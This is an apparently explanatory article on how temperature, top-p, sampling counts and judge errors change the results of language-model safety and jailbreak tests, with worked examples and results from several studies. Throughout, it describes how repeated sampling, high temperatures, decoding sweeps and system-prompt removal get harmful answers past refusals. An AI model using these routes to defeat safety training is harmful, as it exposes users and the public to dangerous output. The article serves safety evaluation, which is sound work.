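# How decoding settings, sample counts and log-probabilities change what AI safety tests find

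## How decoding turns token probabilities into a graded answer

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers train most public models to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive help. Safety tests check whether that training works. Testers send the model harmful requests and count how many of its answers are harmful. Some tests wrap the requests in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal. Developers and governments use these counts to compare models or decide whether one is fit to release.

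A decoding rule uses the model's token probabilities to select one of the many texts the model could produce, and a judge labels that text harmful or harmless. Changing the rule or generating more texts can change the number of texts labeled harmful, even when the model and the prompts stay the same.

### From logits to text

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A typical vocabulary holds between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand of them. At each step the model gives every token a raw score, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that are positive and sum to one. The temperature, T, divides the logits before that conversion. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes it, the probability of a token v with logit z_v is

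P_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities stand unchanged. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between tokens and favour the leaders, while higher ones narrow the gaps and make unlikely tokens more likely. For working by hand there is a simpler form: take the ratio of two tokens' probabilities at T = 1 and raise it to the power 1/T.

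As the temperature T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token. Temperature zero is therefore in principle the same as greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. In practice, some randomness can remain at temperature zero.

Two other common settings discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and samples from them. Top-p sampling does the same with the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95. This set is small when one token is much more likely than the rest and large when many are plausible. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p, traced the incoherence of text sampled without a cut-off to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together making up a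 noticeable share of the draws. If the tail holds 3% of the probability at every step, a 500-token text will almost surely include at least one token from it. By convention, software applies the temperature before the cut-off.

Once a rule has picked a token, the model adds it to the text and computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole text y, given a prompt x, is therefore the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers work with the log-probability, which is a sum:

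log P(y | x) = Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

A refusal of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-probability of about −10.5, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.00003. A random draw is therefore very unlikely to produce that exact wording, even if the model refuses nearly every time. The relevant number for safety is the combined probability of all texts of a kind, such as all refusals, to which any single text contributes little. Greedy decoding may not find even the most probable single text, because it picks the most probable token at each step without considering how that choice affects later tokens.

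### The judge

The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases to match against, or another language model. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) describes model judges as the primary way to evaluate safety at scale. The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an output the judge labels harmful. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, computes ASR by running the model once on each test case, recording 1 if the judge labels the output harmful and 0 if not, and averaging the results.

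Judges make mistakes often enough to matter for everything below. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 pairs of prompts and responses. Phrase matching agreed with the experts 56% of the time. The best judge, Llama-3-70B with a purpose-written prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time. It labelled 11.6% of the harmless responses harmful and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones. The experts agreed with each other only about 95% of the time, so part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as harmful.

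Newer work suggests that judges' errors are also uneven. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran two popular judges on more than five million outputs and found that the judges' verdicts diverged by up to 25% on particular attacks. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) raised a judge's rate of missed harm by as much as 0.24 just by changing the style of the output. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their evaluations when given a safety definition that conflicted with their prior one.

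Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the model generates before grading could also change the attack success rate by up to 30% under older phrase-matching metrics. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, whereas JailbreakBench stops at 150 by default.

### Three quantities

A sentence such as "the model failed on this prompt" can refer to three different things.

The greedy verdict is the judge's label, either safe or harmful, on the one text that greedy decoding produces.

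The harm probability, p, is the chance that one output, sampled for a given prompt at stated settings, is labelled harmful. It equals the summed probability of every text that the judge would label harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way for a single query. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum for texts up to a fixed length, and illustrates it with a tree of continuations in which the greedy path ends in a refusal but the harmful branches have a total probability of 0.28. The stated settings must include the temperature, any top-k or top-p cut-off, the length limit, and the judge with its threshold. Angell and colleagues, for example, use a judge that scores outputs in steps of 0.25, and they count scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful.

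The risk over k attempts is the chance that at least one of k outputs is labelled harmful. If the attempts are independent and each has the same harm probability p, all k are safe with probability (1 − p)^k, so the risk is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Sending one prompt k times, in separate conversations at fixed settings, nearly meets both conditions. Running a whole benchmark does not, because the probability of harm differs from prompt to prompt. Putting the average probability into the formula therefore overstates the risk.

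A small p can quickly become a large risk over repeated samples. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes prompts that show zero risk under greedy decoding but have a 1% to 10% chance of producing a harmful output each time the model is sampled. Over a realistic number of samples, the chance of at least one harmful output reaches tens of percent. A publicly deployed model receives far more queries than any tester sends. Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It would produce one harmful output a day on average, and at least one on about 63% of days.

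The judge's false alarms compound by the same formula. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, a model that never produces anything harmful will appear to fail within 100 attempts 63% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, since a judge that classifies one stock refusal correctly is likely to classify the next one correctly. Even so, Beyer and colleagues recommend that studies with many attempts account for the false positive rate and, where possible, have people check the outputs flagged as harmful.

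### A worked example

Suppose a model's first token determines whether it refuses or gives a compliant, harmful answer. The token begins a refusal with probability 0.97 and a harmful answer with probability 0.03. Suppose also that the judge makes no errors.

Greedy decoding always picks the refusal, so its verdict is safe. At T = 1 the harm probability is 0.03, which makes refusal about 32 times as likely as compliance. Sampling at temperature T raises that ratio to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 the ratio is squared, to about 1,045, and the harm probability falls to about 0.001. At T = 2 the ratio drops to its square root, about 5.7, and the harm probability rises to 0.15.

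| Setting | Harm probability | Risk over 10 attempts | Risk over 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.001 | 1% | 9% |
| T = 1 | 0.03 | 26% | 95% |
| T = 2 | 0.15 | 80% | over 99.9% |

Every row describes the same model and prompt. A tester who takes one greedy answer will record the model as perfectly safe, but an attacker who tries 100 times at T = 1 will almost certainly get a harmful answer.

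Truncation can hide the failure as completely as greedy decoding does. With top-p at 0.95 and T = 1, the refusal token alone reaches the threshold, so top-p sampling excludes the compliant token and the harm probability is exactly zero over any number of attempts. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the refusal token's probability to 0.85, below the threshold, so the compliant token returns with its full probability of 0.15. Readers therefore cannot work out the harm probability from a report that gives the temperature but omits top-p.

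There is a fair amount of evidence that refusals depend heavily on their first words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared models before and after safety training and found that training changed the probabilities of the first few output tokens far more than those of later ones. Even a model without safety training tended to continue safely once its answer began with a refusal phrase. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) use this pattern in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* to detect most refusals after only a few tokens. *Leak@k* (2025) shows a similar effect in models trained to forget particular information, where drawing one sensitive token early sharply raises the probability of the sensitive tokens that follow it.

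The 0.97 is also close to what researchers observe. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and inspecting dialogue systems, reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gave the first token "I", as in "I cannot", an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. Some of the remaining 0.05 will belong to refusals that open with another word, so it is not the probability of a harmful answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) also uses a refusal's first token as its proxy for refusal, in two other models.

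It is less clear that the first sampled token decides the outcome in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the model's internal state at the first reasoning token already predicts, with high accuracy, whether the final answer will refuse. The outcome seems to be settled early in these models, but predicting it from the internal state does not show that sampling the first token settled it.

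When a model has more than two possible first tokens, a greedy refusal doesn't show that refusal is more likely than compliance. Suppose the refusal token has probability 0.4 and two compliant openings have 0.3 each. Greedy decoding refuses, although 60% of sampled answers would comply. The SDialog measurements suggest one way this could happen. On harmless requests, where the model normally complies, the most likely first token had an average probability of only 0.26, so compliance is spread over many first tokens while refusal is concentrated on one. It is unclear whether compliant answers to harmful requests are spread out in the same way.

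Greedy decoding can also overstate harm, because in a two-way choice it rounds each harm probability to 0 or 1. If compliance in the original example had probability 0.60 and refusal 0.40, greedy decoding would comply every time and the test would record a 100% failure rate, even though the model would refuse four times in ten at T = 1. For this prompt, raising the temperature reduces the harm probability, from 0.69 at T = 0.5 to 0.55 at T = 2.

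The rounding errors may cancel over a whole benchmark. If 95 prompts have a harm probability of 0.03 and five have 0.60, the greedy ASR is 5% and the average harm probability at T = 1 is 5.9%. These figures are close, but ten attempts per prompt would produce at least one harmful output on about 30% of the prompts.

A single observed failure is also a poor guide to the failure rate in sampled tests. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), researchers took prompts that had already drawn a harmful response and sent each one another 100 times. At temperature 1, the text prompts succeeded again only 30% of the time on average. At temperature zero, the same kind of prompt tended to succeed nearly always or nearly never, which is largely consistent with the rounding account.

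### What zero failures permits

Suppose a tester draws n independent samples for one prompt and the judge labels none of them harmful. The harm probability p could still be above zero. The probability of getting no harmful labels is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this falls to 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3.

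*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposes the general version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, as a standard measure for safety tests. The bound also works for runs that contain some failures, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the model's output distribution.

If a hundred samples are all clean, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the harm probability is below about 3%. This matches the worked example, where p = 0.03 and a hundred attempts produce no harmful output about 5% of the time. At the same confidence level, a thousand clean samples put the probability below 0.3%, while a single clean sample excludes only probabilities above 95%. To support a claim of less than one in a million, a tester would need about three million clean samples from the same prompt.

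The bound applies only to the next output at the same settings. A hundred clean samples cannot exclude a harm probability just under 3%, which would mean about a 26% chance of at least one harmful output in ten attempts. The bound also covers only harm that the judge detects. In Chao and colleagues' comparison, the first version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, missed 61% of harmful responses. If the judge missed the same share, a 3% bound on labelled harm would correspond to a bound of nearly 8% on actual harm.

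The calculation does not apply to greedy outputs. In principle, a hundred greedy runs of one prompt all produce the same text, so n does not grow. Scholten and colleagues therefore call the greedy result a point estimate and argue that it misses the risks in the rest of the distribution.

### Why testers came to favour one greedy answer

Beyer and colleagues describe greedy decoding as the dominant setup in research on whether models withstand attacks. There are good reasons to use it, including the compute it saves. Mazeika and colleagues assume greedy decoding "to improve evaluation efficiency". Their first study tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, and ten samples per test case would have required ten times as much generating and judging.

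Another reason to use greedy decoding is reproducibility. Chao and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that others could repeat their results, and *Leak@k* gives the same reason for the practice in tests of whether models have forgotten information. Greedy decoding also makes results easier to compare. If two teams run the same prompts on the same model and get different scores, they can look for the cause in the software or the judge, since chance is largely ruled out. Comparison is a real problem in the field, and *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that rebuilt 30 published attacks, notes that some papers omit their decoding details altogether.

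Beyer and colleagues object that deployed chatbots sample their answers, so a greedy test measures a setting that few users encounter. They add that greedy decoding prevents testers from reducing noise by sampling again. Sampled tests can also be made reproducible, which weakens the reproducibility argument for greedy decoding. *Jailbreak Foundry* used fixed random seeds as an alternative to deterministic settings where the software supported them, and a fixed seed makes a run at T = 1 repeatable too. Testers can also publish the sampled outputs or report an interval in which a second team's result should fall.

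The extra computation is a more serious objection to repeated sampling. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, so a greedy test of one attack on one model takes 100 generations. Showing that each prompt has less than a 1% chance of producing a harmful response would take about 300 samples per prompt, none of them harmful. That is 30,000 generations, and a judge would have to assess every one.

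## Experiments that change the temperature

Several research groups have generated extra samples to measure how much decoding settings matter. In an early example, *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Yangsibo Huang, Samyak Gupta and colleagues varied temperature, top-p and top-k on the open-weight models of the time. Howard and colleagues cite it as showing that changing decoding settings is enough to raise the rate of harmful answers substantially. *Q-resafe* (2025), a study of models compressed to save memory, also generated 49 responses to each harmful request under different settings.

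### What a sweep measures

An attacker who sweeps decoding settings can keep the most harmful output for each prompt, and Huang and colleagues scored their attack this way. Such a score can be high even if the settings make no difference, because each setting adds another attempt. If a prompt has a 3% chance of producing a harmful output at every one of 49 settings, one sample per setting gives about a 78% chance (1 − 0.97^49) of at least one harmful output. To isolate the effect of choosing the worst setting for each prompt, a tester would have to draw 49 samples at a single setting, score them the same way, and measure how much higher the sweep's score is.

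The average effect of temperature is how much the mean harm probability changes when every prompt is run at a different temperature. It matters for ordinary users, who get one answer at whatever setting the developer chose. The average effect can be close to zero or negative while the worst-case score approaches 100%.

Huang and colleagues' attack also removed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. Removing it changes the model's input, so the token probabilities shift before any decoding rule applies. Comparing two greedy runs, one with the system prompt and one without, would measure that effect separately.

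*Q-resafe* illustrates sensitivity to decoding settings with a prompt that the model refused at its default temperature of 0.9 but answered at 0.7. This is weak evidence about temperature because, if the outputs were sampled, they could have differed by chance. The model might also have answered on a second draw at 0.9.

### Verdicts that flip while the average barely moves

Newer studies draw several samples at each temperature. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using no jailbreak or system prompt. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures, with top-p and top-k switched off, which produced 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. A request "flips" at a given temperature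 if its five responses do not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| T = 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

More than half of the average rise occurs between T = 0 and T = 0.3, so even a low temperature removes much of the stability of greedy decoding. Many of the flips are mild, however. On average, 24.9% of prompts flipped across their 20 responses. If partial answers count as refusals, the figure drops to 11.4%, so fewer than half of the flipping prompts ever switched between full compliance and a partial answer or refusal.

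The average failure rate did not rise as flips increased. The share of responses that fully complied was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%.

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) found a small rise in the failure rate instead. Broadwater sampled one small model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, 100 times per prompt at each temperature. The failure rate was about 5.5% at T = 0, 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1, a relative increase of nearly 40% from T = 0 to T = 1.

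Broadwater also ran about 225 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o, and found that models with similar scores after three greedy samples could differ up to twofold in their failure rates under repeated sampling. The paper concludes that shallow tests underestimate failure rates. Such tests will miss many of the prompts that fail occasionally, because the chance of noticing that a particular prompt can fail grows with the number of samples. But they don't systematically understate the average failure rate, because the expected share of failures among independent samples is the same whether a tester takes one sample or a hundred.

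The largest of these experiments also varied the precision of the models' parameters. Quantization stores parameters in fewer bits, which makes a model cheaper to run. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1. They covered 161 of the 162 possible combinations and collected 2,000 responses for each, about 322,000 in total. A panel of six models judged the responses.

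Quantizing parameters from 16 bits to 4 left the ASR unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with. Its ASR rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature had a larger effect on consistency. In vulnerable models the flip rate reached 53.0% at T = 1, even where the average ASR changed only modestly. Prasad and Pal also looked for a "double penalty", in which a quantized model would be especially fragile at high temperature. They found none, and the combined effect was mostly smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

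Flip rates and average failure rates can come apart like this because they measure different things. For a prompt with harm probability p and two possible verdicts, the chance that five independent samples disagree is

1 − p^5 − (1 − p)^5.

The chance that five independent samples give mixed verdicts is 14% when the probability of a harmful response is 0.03, and 94% when it is 0.5. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, and the model always refuses 60 of them. The other 40 have harm probabilities close to 0.5, with 20 slightly above and 20 slightly below. If each is a simple choice between refusing and complying, greedy decoding complies with the 20 above, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 20% and no verdict changes between samples. At T = 1 the expected ASR is still about 20%, but roughly 38 of the prompts will give mixed verdicts over five samples. The benchmark average would show no effect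 of temperature, even though each of those 40 prompts now has a nearly even chance of producing a harmful response.

Larsen tested how often a single response matches the majority label of the five sampled at the same temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as judge, it matched 98.7% of the time at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. Larsen concludes that one sample is enough for greedy decoding. One sample is enough to reproduce a greedy result, but that result is little evidence of what the same model does when users sample from it at T = 1. The majority label is also a lenient standard for safety, since a prompt that draws two harmful answers and three refusals counts as refused.

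The effect of temperature varies by model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran the 440 unsafe instructions in the SORRY-Bench benchmark at T = 0 and T = 0.7. They tested two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, and versions of each that they had fine-tuned on ordinary question-and-answer data. The Llama-based models always had a higher average harm score at T = 0.7 than at T = 0, while the Mistral-based models showed no discernible difference.

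Each version was trained five times, changing only the random seed. The ranges of scores across the five copies overlapped so much that a researcher with a single copy could have reached the opposite conclusion about temperature. In the most extreme case, one copy scored 0.73 at T = 0.7 and another scored 0.82.

### Temperatures above one

Most tests stop at T = 1, but some users go higher to get more varied text. Howard and colleagues tested how higher temperatures affect refusals in seven open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, using 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. They recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten responses to each at T = 1, 1.5 and 2, stopping at 128 tokens. They used the votes of three safety classifiers to decide whether each response was a refusal, and a separate detector to identify incoherent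 text.

At T = 2, on average, 91.9% of sampled responses to the refused prompts were still coherent refusals. The lowest rate was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on one set of prompts, and the highest was 97.9%. The next table gives the share of refused prompts for which at least one of the ten samples was a coherent response other than a refusal.

| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
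| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |

A coherent non-refusal is not always harmful, because the models had also refused some harmless prompts, and answering those is an improvement. The table therefore measures how stable the models' refusals are, but not how much harm results when they stop refusing.

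For prompts that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, Howard and colleagues found that between 0.72% and 1.40% of samples at T = 2 were harmful, depending on the model. They call this a low risk, and for a single answer it is. But the figure is an average over samples, and the number of prompts at risk depends on whether the harmful samples are concentrated on a few prompts or spread over many. The 128-token limit also excludes any harm that would appear later in an answer.

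Many refusals persist at T = 2 because raising the temperature moves probability from the most likely opening to alternatives, many of which are also refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, 43% of samples at that temperature departed from the greedy wording within four tokens, but about half of those samples still refused in other words.

### Why the effects range from small to large

Results differ partly because prompts differ in how close they lie to the boundary between refusal and a harmful answer. In the two-way choice from the worked example, raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 replaces the odds of a harmful answer with their square root. A harm probability of one in a million becomes about one in a thousand, which a test with ten samples will almost never detect. A probability of 0.03 becomes 0.15, and a probability of 0.5 stays the same. A benchmark of prompts that the model refuses with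 near certainty will therefore show almost no effect of temperature, while a benchmark with many less certain cases can show a large effect.

Larsen's results vary by subject in this way. Of 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, and the model complied in 45.9% of responses. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Larsen sorted the prompts into subjects by keyword after the fact, and the self-harm group is small, but the difference is large. It also affects how to interpret the headline numbers, because inconsistency about whether to reproduce a copyrighted passage is a different problem from inconsistency about whether to explain how to build a weapon.

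Howard and colleagues' figures also suggest that failures are concentrated in certain prompts. If every refused prompt had the same 8% chance of losing its refusal in each sample, more than half would lose it at least once in ten samples. Across the seven models, an average of 23% did. Some of the gap arises because the 8% includes incoherent outputs, which the ten-sample count leaves out, but much of it is probably due to a minority of prompts that lose their refusals more easily than the rest.

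In the same data, the measured effect of temperature depends heavily on the scoring rule. Averaged over responses, a model loses about 8% of its refusals at T = 2. If a single non-refusal in ten tries counts as a loss, the figure rises to 23% overall and 38% for Gemma-4-E4B.

Studies also differ in their temperature ranges and cut-offs. Fraser and colleagues used min-p, a cut-off that discards every token with a probability below a set fraction of the top token's, in their case a tenth. At T = 0.7, min-p would remove the compliant opening from the worked example, just as top-p did at T = 1. Such a cut-off hides the effect of temperature on prompts the model strongly refuses, leaving it visible only on prompts where the model is closer to complying. Larsen used no cut-off, and Howard and colleagues used a different one for almost every model family.

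The effect of temperature also depends on how the model divides probability among possible openings. Suppose a refusal has probability 0.2 and eight compliant openings have 0.1 each. Greedy decoding produces the refusal, while sampling produces a compliant opening 67% of the time at T = 0.5, 80% at T = 1 and 85% at T = 2. Compliance keeps rising even though it was already the likelier outcome. If a single compliant opening had probability 0.8 instead, compliance would fall as the temperature rose. Such differences might explain why Fraser and colleagues' Llama-based models became more harmful with temperature even though some of them already complied with most requests. Nobody appears to have checked this.

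High temperatures also make text incoherent, and how this affects the score depends on the judge. When Howard and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B with its standard top-p of 0.9, their detector flagged 70.5% of outputs as degenerate at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2. They had to switch to a stricter sampling cut-off before they could measure refusals.

Larsen suggests that compliance may have been lowest at T = 1 because some answers were incoherent, and a garbled answer does not help with the harmful request. This is plausible for tests without a cut-off, where long answers will usually include some very improbable tokens, but Larsen did not measure coherence. If the explanation is right, the model became less useful to an attacker at T = 1 without becoming more likely to refuse.

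Other judges count garbled text as a failure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent unchanged requests repeatedly at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. A check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, a model judge gave 50%, and an informal manual review gave 42%. The paper does not establish how many of the extra successes under repeated sampling are incoherent outputs that the evaluator wrongly counted. In the four-model comparison, Broadwater counts both incoherent and harmful responses as failures. Broadwater's measure could therefore rise and Larsen's fall because of similar changes in the models' behaviour.

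Raising the temperature can also lower the failure rate because sampling lets the model sometimes refuse prompts that it always complies with under greedy decoding. The drop Larsen reports at T = 1 is consistent with both this explanation and lost coherence. To tell them apart, a tester would need to know whether the responses that stopped complying became refusals or nonsense.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

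In Larsen's experiment, 7.8% of prompts flipped at T = 0, where there is no random sampling. Some flips came from the judge and others from the arithmetic of the computers that run the models.

To compute a logit, a computer adds up thousands of small products and rounds as it goes, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, suppose it keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

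Rounding makes results vary only when the order of addition changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why it changes, crediting the explanation to researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the software picks an order of addition that depends on the size and shape of the batch. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits depending on what else the server is handling. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the lab identifies this changing load as the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying outputs.

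Most of these differences are far too small to matter. But when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a change in the last digit can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Greedy decoding then picks a different token, and the rest of the text may diverge because every later token depends on the ones before it.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. Three of the batches reproduced the original text exactly, but in a batch of eight identical prompts, the output changed at token 58. A test of one prompt can show that batching sometimes changes greedy output, but not how often.

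Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) repeated greedy tests under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With 16-bit numbers (BF16), one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9%. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. Reasoning models varied more than others because their longer outputs give near-ties between tokens more chances to occur. The 9% figure is for mathematics and doesn't carry over to refusals, which are usually settled within a few tokens.

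In Larsen's safety-test data, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of prompts at T = 0, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Most of Qwen's differences in wording did not change the verdict, which flipped on just 9.2% of prompts.

Variation among greedy runs is not a substitute for sampling. A hundred greedy runs will produce different texts only where near-ties occur, and how often each text appears depends on the server's load and hardware, not on the model's probabilities. The share of harmful outputs among these runs therefore does not estimate the probability of harm at T = 1. Broadwater interprets the 5.5% failure rate at T = 0 as evidence of random failures even under conservative settings. Some of the failures may be random, but a prompt that fails on all 100 greedy runs raises the average as much as many prompts that each fail occasionally.

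### Judges that sample

The verdicts of a language-model judge also depend on decoding settings. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examines aisev, an open-source safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool calls its judge without setting a temperature, so the judge runs at the hosting company's default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on some items near the pass/fail boundary disagreed up to about half the time.

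Setting the judge's temperature to zero made its verdicts more consistent, but some still changed between calls. In 690 calls to judges from two providers, the verdict changed on one or two of seven borderline items, even when Tamba forced greedy decoding by setting top-k to 1. Seven items chosen for being borderline can't show how often this happens in a full benchmark. Some newer models no longer accept a temperature setting, so even this partial fix is unavailable for them.

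*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly asked two models to judge the same material on general questions. When the temperature dropped from 1 to 0, the rate of changed verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one of the 29 questions, the rate was still 50% at temperature 0.

A judge's random errors compound in flip rates, as they do over repeated attempts. If the judge errs 1% of the time, a prompt that the model refuses five times out of five will still appear to flip about 5% of the time. That is close to the flip rates Larsen reports at T = 0, which are 4.9% for Gemma and 5.1% for Llama. The same errors would shift the average failure rate by at most one percentage point.

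Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1.0 and checked its consistency on prompts where all five greedy responses were exactly the same, so any disagreement between labels must come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels for only 1 of 643 such prompts from Llama, so judge noise explains little of Llama's instability. For Qwen 2.5, it gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 (5.8%), so it caused at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at T = 0. If the same rate held for all 876 prompts, the judge alone would produce about 51 flips, although prompts with identical responses may not be typical of the rest. Larsen could not run this check on Gemma or Qwen 3.

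The choice of judge matters, and so does the judge's consistency. The larger Llama model and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same label to 89.1% of the responses that both labelled. When Larsen kept only those responses, the flip rate over all temperatures fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This doesn't show that the judges caused the difference, because the responses they labelled differently are also the most likely to be borderline. Testers can separate noise in the judge's labels from variation in the responses by saving every response and sending each one to the judge several times. Tamba recommends that testing tools report the safety score together with how often the judge gives the same response different labels.

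## Experiments that repeat the same prompt

Five or ten samples per prompt can show that verdicts change between answers, but they will rarely catch harm that occurs once in a thousand answers. Angell and colleagues looked for these rarer failures by sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. They sent the requests as written, without a jailbreak.

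### Ten thousand answers to each request

Five safety-trained open-weight models answered each request once under greedy decoding and 10,000 times at T = 1, producing more than 15 million outputs. StrongREJECT's judge, a small language model trained for the task, scored the outputs. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one output labelled harmful.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples at T = 1 | Increase (percentage points) |
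|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 62.3 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 26.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 17.6 |

For Olmo-3-7B, the best performer, the greedy test found one failing request out of 313, and repeated sampling found about 56. The share of failing requests rose steadily with the number of samples in every model. The models are fairly small, date from 2024 and 2025, and don't write out their reasoning before answering, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest current systems.

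Some of the outputs that count as harmful are fairly mild. In one published example, Llama-3.1-8B responds to a request about forged identity documents by warning that making them is illegal, then offering general steps for educational purposes. The judge gave this reply 0.75, just enough to count as harmful.

The comparison changes the temperature and the number of answers together. Results for one sampled answer per request at T = 1 would separate the two effects, but the table doesn't include them. The experiments in the previous section suggest that temperature alone would add little. If it raised failures by a relative 40%, as it did in Broadwater's test, Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate would go from 1.6% to about 2.2%. Repetition probably accounts for most of the remaining increase, although repeating a prompt only finds more failures because the temperature is above zero.

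*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a cleaner test, which varies only the number of answers per request. The researchers sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2-7B at T = 0.8. With one answer per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. With 100, every judge recorded a success on at least half of the requests, and an informal manual review found harmful answers to about 21 requests that had looked safe.

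### Why "at least one" is not a rate

In their table, Angell and colleagues count a request that fails once in 10,000 samples the same as one that fails 9,000 times. For Llama-3.1-8B, 74.0% of requests failed at least once, so the average harm probability could be anywhere from 0.0074%, if each of those requests failed once, to 74%, if each failed every time.

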